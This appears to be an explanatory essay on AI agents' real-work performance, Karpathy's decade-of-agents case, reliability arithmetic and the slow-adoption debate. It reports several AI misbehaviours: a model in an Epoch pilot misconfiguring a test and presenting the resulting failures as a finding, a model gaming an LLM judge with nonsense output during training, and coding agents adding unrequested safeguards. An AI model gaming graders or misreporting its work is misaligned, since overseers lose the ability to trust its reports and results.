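Astra's score suggests that skill in mathematics carries over only partly. Astra had set the record in mathematics, yet it completed half as many projects as Fable 5.2 and about as many as Opus 5.5. Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.2 on more work of this kind, or Fable 5.2 may generalize better. Outsiders can't tell which, because companies don't publish their training tasks. Either explanation would be consistent with Douglas and Bricken's claim about office work, since that claim doesn't depend on transfer for common tasks. Only better generalization would answer Patel's point about the biologist.

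### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tested models on its staff's own jobs. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch then built a larger test of 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

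In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. The graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes. Because the models may have met the easier criteria, the researchers don't take the score to mean that models are 65% of the way to automating the work.

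Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

Newer models did better a month later, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the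 main findings.

"None on any task" sounds worse than it is, partly because Epoch removes tasks that models can do. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began making acceptable charts most of the time, and now partly automates that step. The sample is also small and from one employer with high standards. Still, the models were weakest at deciding what matters, which is also where a checker is hardest to write. Having a checker isn't always enough, either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique that would produce a measurable gain, and the best achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human paper.

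Other tests of professional work give very different numbers. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists 75.5% for the best model on tasks in banking, law and consulting that take people several hours. Mercor recruits experts to make training data for AI companies, so its tasks may resemble the ones that models train on. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports 12% for the best model on tasks from finance, law, chip design and other valuable fields. (This Patel is Dylan Patel, not the podcast's host.) Since both sets include law and finance, the gap probably depends more on how hard the tasks are and how strictly they are marked than on the profession.

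Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He finds that it still falls well behind people in important areas, but says that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors. That makes them harder to describe and probably harder to turn into training tasks.

Companies might get around this by having models grade work against rubrics, as Douglas suggested. Hong's results are discouraging because the models preferred their own work to better work by people. A company that used such a model as a grader would reward the next model for the same faults. Rubrics written by experts reduce the problem for common tasks, but nobody will write them for one laboratory's slides.

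## Andrej Karpathy's case that capable agents are a decade away

In October 2025, Patel asked Andrej Karpathy why he spoke of a "decade of agents" while others were calling 2025 the year of agents. In his answer, Karpathy proposed much the same test that Epoch AI used a year later, when it judged its models by the standards it applies to employees. He drew on his experience co-founding OpenAI and then leading Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022.

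### An agent as an intern

In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said people should think of an agent as an employee or intern they might hire. He asked when Patel would rather give work to Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than to one of his staff. Karpathy said Patel wouldn't yet because the agents "just don't work", and that fixing all their problems would take about ten years.

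This is a much higher bar than the usual one. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he wrote about the interview. In his post about it, Willison (2025) explained that he meant LLMs that are good at running tools in a loop, which already existed. He agreed that agents able to replace people weren't coming in 2025, so he and Karpathy disagreed only about what "agent" means.

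The title applies the decade to AGI, but in the conversation Karpathy gave that figure for agents. He used OpenAI's original definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Mowshowitz noticed the difference in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. A decade seemed to him a very long time for useful agents but less strange for full AGI, and he suspected that the kind of agent Karpathy described would have to be more or less an AGI.

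Patel asked why capable agents would take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy answered that he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. The problems seemed solvable but hard to him, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". He did not give a model or a probability for this estimate.

Karpathy had made one of these early attempts himself at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, years before LLMs. It pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had little to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and Karpathy concluded that the field had repeatedly tried to build the complete system too early.

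In a follow-up post that Mowshowitz quotes, Karpathy called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI house party, which implies that the other guests expected AGI in one or two years. But Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI".

Karpathy's experience is a good reason to distrust the shortest forecasts, but not to choose ten years over five. He also assumed that AI would change about as much in the next ten years as in the last ten. He had once rebuilt a 1989 neural network for reading handwritten digits and found that 33 years of better algorithms halved its error. Reducing the error further took ten times as much data and much longer training. He inferred that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together, with none dominating. Mowshowitz thought the assumption of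 a steady pace might be the main disagreement, because he expected AI to speed up its own development. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before supports Mowshowitz's view, at least for well-specified tasks.

### What the models lacked

Karpathy said the agents of 2025 weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer through its screen, handled too few kinds of input besides text, and had no lasting memory. He compared a model's context to what a person experiences in a day. He suggested that during sleep the brain distils some of that day into its connections, a stage LLMs lack.

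Karpathy looked for other gaps by comparing AI models with parts of the brain. He likened the transformer to cortex, because it can learn patterns in almost any kind of data, and written reasoning to the prefrontal cortex. He saw no clear counterpart to the hippocampus, which helps form memories, or to the amygdala. Mowshowitz objected that a list of brain parts doesn't show which abilities are missing. Karpathy himself had said that engineers needn't copy the brain, so his list is better evidence of how much he thought was missing than of how long it would take to add.

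Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible" because it rewards the wrong turns in a successful attempt along with the right ones, whereas a person goes back over a solution and works out which parts went well. But he thought earlier training methods were much worse, since they only imitated people, while reinforcement learning can find solutions that no person would have thought of.

Patel asked why companies didn't score each step instead of only the final answer. Karpathy said they were trying to, with LLMs as judges, but that a model in training will find answers that fool the judge. In one case he described, a model suddenly began to get perfect marks in mathematics. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge had never seen and rated as certainly correct. Developers can train the judge to mark this string as wrong, but other wrong answers will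 still fool it. He thought this method might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 1,000.

Karpathy saw a related problem with letting models study. A person who reads a book thinks about it and discusses it with friends. An LLM could write its own reflections on a chapter and train on them. Each reflection would look fine, but ten of them would be nearly the same, and a model that trains on too many of them gets worse. He expected LLMs to need about three to five more advances in training methods, each as large as reinforcement learning.

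### The unusual codebase

Karpathy's most direct evidence came from his own programming. He had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage of building a simple version of ChatGPT. He spent a little over a month on it and found coding agents almost no help.

Nanochat trains a model on eight chips at once, and the chips have to combine their corrections to the weights. Most programmers use a standard component for this. Karpathy had written his own, and the coding models he used kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added safeguards he didn't need and used out-of-date commands. He mostly wrote the code himself and let a model complete the lines he had started.

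The agents did help Karpathy with a routine report and with rewriting one component in Rust, a programming language he didn't know well. He already understood the Python version and had tests to check the Rust one. So the agents were useful where they had many examples or a way to check the result.

Patel noted that this mattered for the intelligence explosion, since AI research largely involves writing code that nobody has written before. Karpathy agreed that this was part of why his timelines were longer. But he was drawing on his own experience with one project, and according to Wiblin (2026), he completely reversed his view of coding agents two months later.

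### Ghosts, and a smaller core

Karpathy partly blamed memorization for the models' trouble with nanochat. They had seen so much ordinary code that they mistook his for ordinary code. He wanted to strip out most of what a model has memorized and keep a "cognitive core" that knows how to reason and experiment and looks up facts when it needs them. He guessed that in 20 years a core with a billion parameters could hold a very productive conversation. The leading models of 2025 had around a trillion. He said current models have to be so large because a typical page in their training data is garbage, and they use most of their capacity to memorize it.

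Patel thought a billion parameters might be too many, given how fast small models were improving. Mowshowitz thought it was too few, and doubted that anyone can separate intelligence from knowledge. He said that if he were just as clever but knew far less, he would in practice be rather dumb. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 supports Mowshowitz's view a little, since the model did well at them despite all it had memorized.

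The core was also part of Karpathy's answer to Richard Sutton, who wanted an agent that learns everything from experience, as he thought a squirrel does. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) agreed that LLMs depend on people at every stage and that animals don't learn from supervised examples, but he didn't accept that animals start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, which it could never learn to do by twitching its muscles at random until something worked. Evolution has already done most of the training. Nobody can rerun evolution, so companies train on internet text instead, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution". The result is a "ghost", an imperfect copy of humanity assembled from its documents.

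Patel replied that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must have given us a way to learn more than it gave us knowledge. Karpathy saw some merit in this. He said pretraining both fills the model with facts and builds general circuits for learning from context, and that only the circuits are worth keeping.

Patel's objection weakens the comparison with evolution, but not Karpathy's practical point that text gives a learner somewhere to start. Karpathy therefore took a position between Sutton and the optimists. He thought LLMs were a sound base, so he didn't expect the field to have to start again, but he also thought they still lacked a lot.

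### The march of nines

Karpathy said he got many of his intuitions from self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986. In about 2014 a friend at Waymo, then Google's self-driving project, took him on a drive around Palo Alto that went perfectly, and he thought the product was close. More than ten years later he still didn't consider the problem solved, because there were few cars, they cost too much to run, and people supervised them from remote centres.

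Karpathy argued that capable agents are a decade away because of what he called a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and each additional nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. In five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines.

Long tasks need many nines because errors add up. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps H that an agent completes with probability s:

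H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

The first two rows show why an impressive demonstration can be useless as a product. The last column is more encouraging, because each additional nine of reliability makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, where a rise from 99% to 99.9% looks like a slowdown despite this tenfold gain.

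Karpathy's rule therefore roughly fits METR's trend. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of a task, each added nine of reliability corresponds to about 3.3 doublings of METR's time horizon. At seven months per doubling, that takes 23 months, close to the 20 to 30 months per nine at Tesla. At three and a half months per doubling, it takes about a year. Five more nines would take about ten years at the slower rate and five at the faster one. Karpathy didn't derive his date this way, but the calculation shows that the march of nines doesn't by itself imply a decade, because the timeline depends on how many nines a job needs and how fast they come.

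### When errors aren't independent

The formula assumes that one error ruins the task and that errors don't affect each other. Sinha and colleagues tested the second assumption with a very easy task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

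Some of this decline came from the growing context, but the models also did worse after seeing their own mistakes. When the researchers put more wrong totals into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering didn't. GPT-5 carried out over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Agents can also repair errors, which the formula does not account for. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors before they do any harm. Only 0.1% of steps then remain wrong, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This adds another nine of reliability, from 99% to 99.9% per step, even if the model makes as many mistakes as before. A coding agent can repair an error when a test fails. Repair is much harder when nothing reveals the mistake, and impossible when the mistake is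 a car crash.

Errors can also cluster. A hundred runs of 100 steps, at a 1% error rate, contain about 100 errors. If five runs contain 20 errors each, the other 95 succeed, compared with about 37 if errors were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes something like this in Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it had a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. The survey treats the independence of errors as only a useful first assumption.

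For an employer, this pattern is better than the formula suggests on most days and worse on a few. Karpathy thought those few bad days matter in software, as they do in driving, because one mistake could leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that an agent writes code so fast that it would cause a rare disaster much sooner than a person would.

Patel thought the comparison with cars was too gloomy in other respects. Much of the work on cars had gone into basic perception and common sense, which LLMs now provide, so moving an AI into a new job might be more like taking a working car to a new city. A company can also copy a model, whereas it has to build each additional car. Karpathy granted that software is far easier to change than anything physical. But he wasn't sure how much LLMs really provide without further work, and he expected agents to run into the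 same trouble with law, insurance and public opinion.

### AGI and 2% growth

Karpathy expected even AGI to leave economic growth at about 2% a year. He had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in economic output figures and couldn't see either, because each spread slowly and blended into the same curve. He saw AI as more of the same automation. When Patel asked whether AI would raise growth or only keep it at 2%, as the internet had, Karpathy said it would keep it at 2%.

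Patel argued against this for several minutes. He said AGI would itself be a worker, unlike other inventions, which help workers. Billions of additional minds could start companies and find their own place in the economy, he argued, as skilled immigrants do. He added that growth had already risen from about 0.2% to 2% during the Industrial Revolution without any single magical invention, and that Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by over 10% a year for decades.

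Karpathy answered that Patel was assuming a sudden jump, a "God in a box" that can do everything. He expected AI that does some things, fails at others and spreads gradually. He also doubted the records from before the Industrial Revolution, and said he was willing to be convinced.

If AI arrives gradually, growth could also rise gradually rather than stay at 2%. Karpathy's own figures also make 2% hard to defend. He guessed that work people could do from home makes up 10 to 20% of the economy. If AI doubled the output of that work in ten years, at unchanged prices, it would add one to two percentage points to annual growth. For the total to stay at 2%, other sources of growth would have to shrink by as much. Mowshowitz put the share of knowledge work far higher, at around 75% of economic value, and thought Karpathy was being inconsistent, since he also predicted an exponential that would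 get "extremely vertical". Karpathy's prediction of 2% growth is reasonable for AI that still leaves important work to people, but much less so for AGI as he defines it, which would leave them none.

### The intern test in late 2026

A year after the interview, Anthropic was giving its agents a lot of the work it might once have given to junior staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the agents its employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that junior posts fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, though the company tripled in size over the past year. In April about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

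Those managers sometimes did prefer the agent, so their answer to Karpathy's question had changed. But Anthropic sells these agents, and much of its work is code that a program can test. The agents also need a lot of attention. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working. Even non-technical employees would need half their week just to read what their agents write.

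Interns need supervision too, but less as they learn the job. Of the abilities Karpathy listed, models have improved most at using a computer, while their lasting memory still depends largely on notes. The evidence of progress is weaker outside software. Wiblin describes a real café and a real shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and concludes that models still struggle with work this messy.

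## Whether slow adoption explains the small economic effect

Karpathy expected AI to spread so gradually that economic growth would stay at about 2%. Many people use slow adoption, or diffusion, to explain why such capable models have changed so little of the economy. Patel doubts this explanation and thinks AI brings in little revenue mainly because it can't yet do most jobs.

People use "diffusion" for at least three claims, though, and Patel's objection is much stronger against some of them than others.

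### What people mean by diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think firms will adopt AI slowly because they adopt every technology slowly. They published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they say they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving fast, because AI brings benefits only when people use it. That takes new products, habits and working methods, and sometimes new laws. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

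Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, divided the process into four stages:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | LLMs | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps | Models that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to learn |
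| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The last stage can take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and work around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it.

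Erdil and Besiroglu argue instead that even a firm that adopts AI eagerly has to wait for other industries to come up with matching innovations, for supply chains to improve, and for people to want the new products. Besiroglu told Patel that a shortage of good reasoning isn't the main thing holding the world back. Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth once the economy has made these changes.

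The boldest claim is that AI is already capable enough to transform the economy and that only habit and regulation prevent it from doing so. Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in June 2025 that people sometimes told him existing AI would transform the economy far more than the internet had, even if progress stopped. Bricken's forecast about white-collar work is close to this claim, but it depends on companies first training models on data from each job.

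### Why a true substitute should spread fast

Patel answered in the same essay that large companies were holding back because they found it hard to get ordinary human work out of a model, not because their managers were "too stodgy". In December he called the diffusion explanation "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He argued that a human-level AI would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up the skills of the AI workers already there. Hiring a person is also risky because it is hard to tell who is good, whereas a company could start another copy of a model it already trusted. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so Patel expects them to take on human-level AI much faster.

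He also quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who had asked how skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately. Byrnes argued that AGI could fit in the same way.

This argument is strong for AI that can do a whole job. Such an AI could take over an existing position, with the same manager and the same inbox, and the firm wouldn't have to change much. But an AI that can do 70% of a job doesn't fit into any existing position. Somebody has to split the job up, decide who checks the AI's part and find someone to do the rest, which is the slow reorganisation Narayanan and Kapoor describe. So firms may be slow to adopt AI because it lacks abilities, and evidence of slow adoption doesn't refute Patel.

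The comparison with immigrants is weaker where the law decides who may do the work. A skilled doctor who moves to another country often has to requalify before seeing patients. Human-level AI would face similar rules, and perhaps stricter ones.

Radiology shows how hard it can be to tell the explanations apart. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasts still show the profession growing for decades, apparently not because radiologists are known to do anything better than AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Patel could reply that AI still can't do whatever else the job involves.

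Patel gave another reason why a model that matches an average worker might earn little. In office work, he said, a few top people produce a large share of the value, so anyone who compares a model with the median worker will overestimate what it can earn. For the same reason, he thought the economic effect might be explosive once models match the best people.

### Revenue against wages

Patel's main evidence was revenue. He wrote in December 2025 that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies' revenue was about one ten-thousandth of that. If models were at the level of AGI, he argued, customers would willingly spend trillions a year on them.

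AI revenue has grown a lot since. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The table multiplies each figure by four to get an annual rate, then compares that rate with $20 trillion, Erdil's estimate of what the world pays each year for work that people can do remotely.

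| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue, annual rate | Share of $20 trillion | Wages divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $5.6 billion | 0.03% | About 3,600 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.34% | About 290 |

The gap shrank by a factor of 12 in one year but is still very large. If the whole industry's revenue were three times Anthropic's, it would equal about 1% of those wages.

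Revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI does, however, because customers may pay far less for AI than for a person. If an AI company charges $5 for work that would cost $100 in wages, $68 billion of revenue would correspond to almost $1.4 trillion of human work, or 7% of the total. Patel himself expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, which should keep prices down, so customers might never have to spend trillions on AGI even if they were willing to. Revenue can also overstate how much human work AI replaces, since some customers buy AI for work they would never have paid a person to do.

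The comparison shows that AI is far from doing most knowledge work, which few people dispute, but it doesn't show whether the reason is limited ability or slow adoption. The growth rate is more informative. Spending rose twelvefold in a year, which is hard to reconcile with firms needing decades to start buying AI, though they could still need decades to reorganise around it. New models came out throughout that year, so the rise fits Patel's view that customers pay for AI soon after it becomes useful to them.

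### Amodei's two exponentials

In *Dario Amodei*, released in February 2026, Patel put his "cope" argument to Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei agreed that some people use diffusion as a buzzword to suggest that AI doesn't matter. He also made fun of the opposite view, in which AI starts to improve itself and Dyson spheres appear nanoseconds later. He said that what models can do and how far they spread through the economy are both growing exponentially, which is fast but not instant.

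Amodei's best evidence was Claude Code, which individual developers and start-ups adopt many months before a large food company does. At the large company, it has to pass legal, security and compliance checks. Executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. Both kinds of customer get the same model, so its abilities can't explain most of the delay, although a large company may also have older software that is harder to work on. The example shows that slow adoption is real, but it suggests a delay of months for a product that is easy to install.

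Amodei told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," and said that if anyone had what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", everyone in Washington would know. He also said that models' unreliability at operating a computer was holding back their use, so part of the delay he describes is due to the models' limited abilities.

Amodei put the chance of such a system within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or possibly as many as five. He used medicine to explain why the revenue wouldn't be immediate. Even if AI found a cure for every disease, companies would have to manufacture the drugs and get them approved. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and polio survives in remote places 50 years after the vaccine, by his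 count. Besiroglu makes much the same point, but Amodei expects most delays to be far shorter.

Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing power if Amodei expected AGI so soon. Amodei said that data centres take a year or two to build, so he has to guess future revenue. The company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of the year and $1 trillion a year later. But if he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and revenue was only $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He preferred to buy less and risk having more customers than the company could serve.

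A shortage of chips, as well as limited ability or slow adoption, may be keeping revenue small. Fortune reports that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that pays extra for chips at short notice probably isn't short of customers.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion in mid-August, well above the roughly $42 billion that tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have produced by then. But growth from one quarter to the next had slowed from about 144% to 47%, a rate that amounts to less than fivefold growth a year. Amodei had guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

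Patel doubted that coding was a good guide to other work. A codebase records much of what a new employee would have to learn, he said, and few other jobs have anything like it. Software is also easy to test, and a developer can start using a coding agent without asking many people. AI's fast spread in programming therefore fits both explanations, since AI is better at programming than at most other work and programming is also easier to hand over.

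### Land, supply chains and zoning

Physical production would delay the economic effects of even a perfect AI. Douthat pressed Kokotajlo on this in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Kokotajlo expected superintelligent AI to work out quickly how to automate plumbing, partly because it would learn more from each experiment. Douthat, who has written about zoning in American politics, said he was sceptical of the timeline but not of the final outcome. He argued that even if an AI knew how to build robot plumbers, the factories would need land and supply chains, and people would still control both. He would bet on five to ten years between the best design and large numbers of factories.

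Kokotajlo called this reasonable but guessed that it would go substantially faster. In *AI 2027*, the government sets up special economic zones without red tape and helps AI companies get money, materials and workers. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose AI advisers say they could transform the economy in one year with the government's help, or in ten under existing rules. He thought the president would be very sympathetic because China would be in the same race.

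Kokotajlo's reply addresses permits better than supply chains. A government can suspend zoning rules inside a zone, but opening a mine or building a chip factory would still take time. The reply also depends on already having superintelligent advisers, so it is little help in predicting how fast AI will spread before then, which is the period Patel and Amodei were arguing about.

### What the adoption figures count

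In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Kokotajlo's team also dispute that adoption is slow. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to detect sepsis, when the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Doctors started using ChatGPT themselves without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. The team cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions and use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

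Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". They care about how long people use AI and what they do with it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is so far from the 76% in the other survey that the two almost certainly measured different things, and neither shows how much work AI took over.

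Hours of use are a better measure. According to Narayanan, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the gain by the share of hours gives 25%, so the estimate is based on the assumption that AI made people about a quarter more productive while they used it. The total gain was small mainly because people used AI for so few hours. These figures come from August 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

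People sometimes don't use an ability that is available to them. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. The low figure is evidence of slow diffusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but the later rise shows that a better product can sometimes remove a barrier almost at once.

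Heavy use doesn't guarantee a large effect either. Amodei distinguished between AI writing 90% of the lines of code, AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, and companies needing 90% fewer engineers. He said people had mistaken his forecast of the first for a forecast of the last. Patel asked where the new software was if programmers had become so productive. He also cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, but he put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20%.

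Employment figures from late 2026 are equally hard to interpret. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, a gap of about 1% of American employment. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

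The report lists AI as a possible cause. That would fit the pattern, because a firm with partly capable AI can leave a post empty more easily than it can reorganise around a dismissal. But the decline had begun by April 2023, only a month after GPT-4 came out, when AI could do very little office work unsupervised. Something else must have started it, even if AI has added to it since.

### Telling slow adoption from missing ability

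In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI will spread fairly gradually before "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Gradual adoption in 2026 therefore doesn't favour either side. They also agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed.

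Some observations could separate the explanations sooner:

| What to look at | If adoption is the main limit | If ability is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of a model that doesn't change | They keep growing for years as firms learn to use it | They soon level off |
| New firms built around AI | They need few staff and undercut older rivals | They hire people for much the same work |
| Agents with full access to a job's files and accounts | They do the job well | They make mistakes no employer would accept |

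If Besiroglu is right about complementary changes, finished AI work should also pile up at the next stage, with drug candidates waiting for trials and designs waiting for factories.

Sales of an unchanged model are almost impossible to observe, because companies replace their models every few months. The clearest results so far come from the test with full access. In Epoch AI's trial on its own work, where no legal department restricted the models' use, no model met the standard for employees on any task. Anthropic has strong reasons to use its own agents, but it tripled its staff in about a year. That also suggests the models lack the necessary ability, though Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, so it would have needed more people in any case.

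According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a good test because such an assistant would not need consultants or new working methods.

Slow adoption can also keep AI from gaining new abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing real work, as self-driving cars did over two decades. If so, AI can't improve much faster than workplaces adopt it. Kokotajlo's team reply that this limit depends on how much data AI needs to learn, which AI research might reduce. They add that AI companies can adopt their own models without waiting for anyone else. If they are right, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay AGI.

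Freelance work may be the best place to look for slow adoption that isn't caused by the limits of AI's ability. Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a paid professional on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and a single client can switch to AI without going through a procurement department. If clients still send nearly all such work to people, adoption seems to be lagging behind ability. But a client can't tell in advance which projects will succeed, and checking the result takes time and skill. If that is what puts clients off, giving people more time to get used to the models won't help until the models become more reliable.

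## What long interviews bring out that papers do not

Amodei explained how a large company buys a coding agent because Patel had told him slow adoption was a poor excuse. Many of Patel's interviews work this way. He asks for a forecast and its basis, raises somebody else's objection, and keeps going until the guest concedes the point, refines it or changes the subject. The answers often include things guests leave out of their written work, such as how sure they are or what would count as being right, and they also include mistakes that nobody in the room can catch.

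### What a forecast means

In April 2025 Patel asked Alexander and Kokotajlo how good AI would be at using a computer by the end of that year. Kokotajlo first answered in general terms, so Patel asked how much of a specific job an agent could do. The job was to organise a happy hour at Patel's office by inviting the right people and ordering the right food, perhaps half an hour's work.

Kokotajlo guessed that by December something would "kind of do that, but unreliably". He expected somebody to post online that an agent had successfully run their party, while anyone who let it run their life would see it make hilarious mistakes. *AI 2027* also has unreliable agents ordering food in 2025, but "unreliable" could mean almost anything. His answer to Patel shows that he would have counted one successful party as fulfilling the forecast. That makes the forecast clearer but also quite easy to meet,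 because with thousands of people trying, somebody's party would probably go well.

Patel also asks different guests the same question, which makes their answers easier to compare. In Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, an interview on another podcast, he said he had asked many AI researchers why more data and computing power should produce intelligence at all. Researchers can show in a paper that models improve with scale without saying why they think this happens.

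### Reasons that guests don't publish

Alexander told Patel that he trusted the new scenario partly because he thought Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had turned out almost exactly right. Kokotajlo was more modest about it and explained why it stopped in 2026. He had meant to continue to superintelligence, but when he reached 2027 in the forecast, AI was starting to automate research and he found it too confusing to predict. He "basically chickened out", deleted the last chapter and published the rest.

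In 2021 Kokotajlo didn't trust himself to forecast what would happen once AI sped up its own development. Nobody could have learned this from the published forecast, and it weakens Alexander's argument. Kokotajlo's successful predictions cover the years before that point, but the boldest claims in *AI 2027* are about what happens afterwards.

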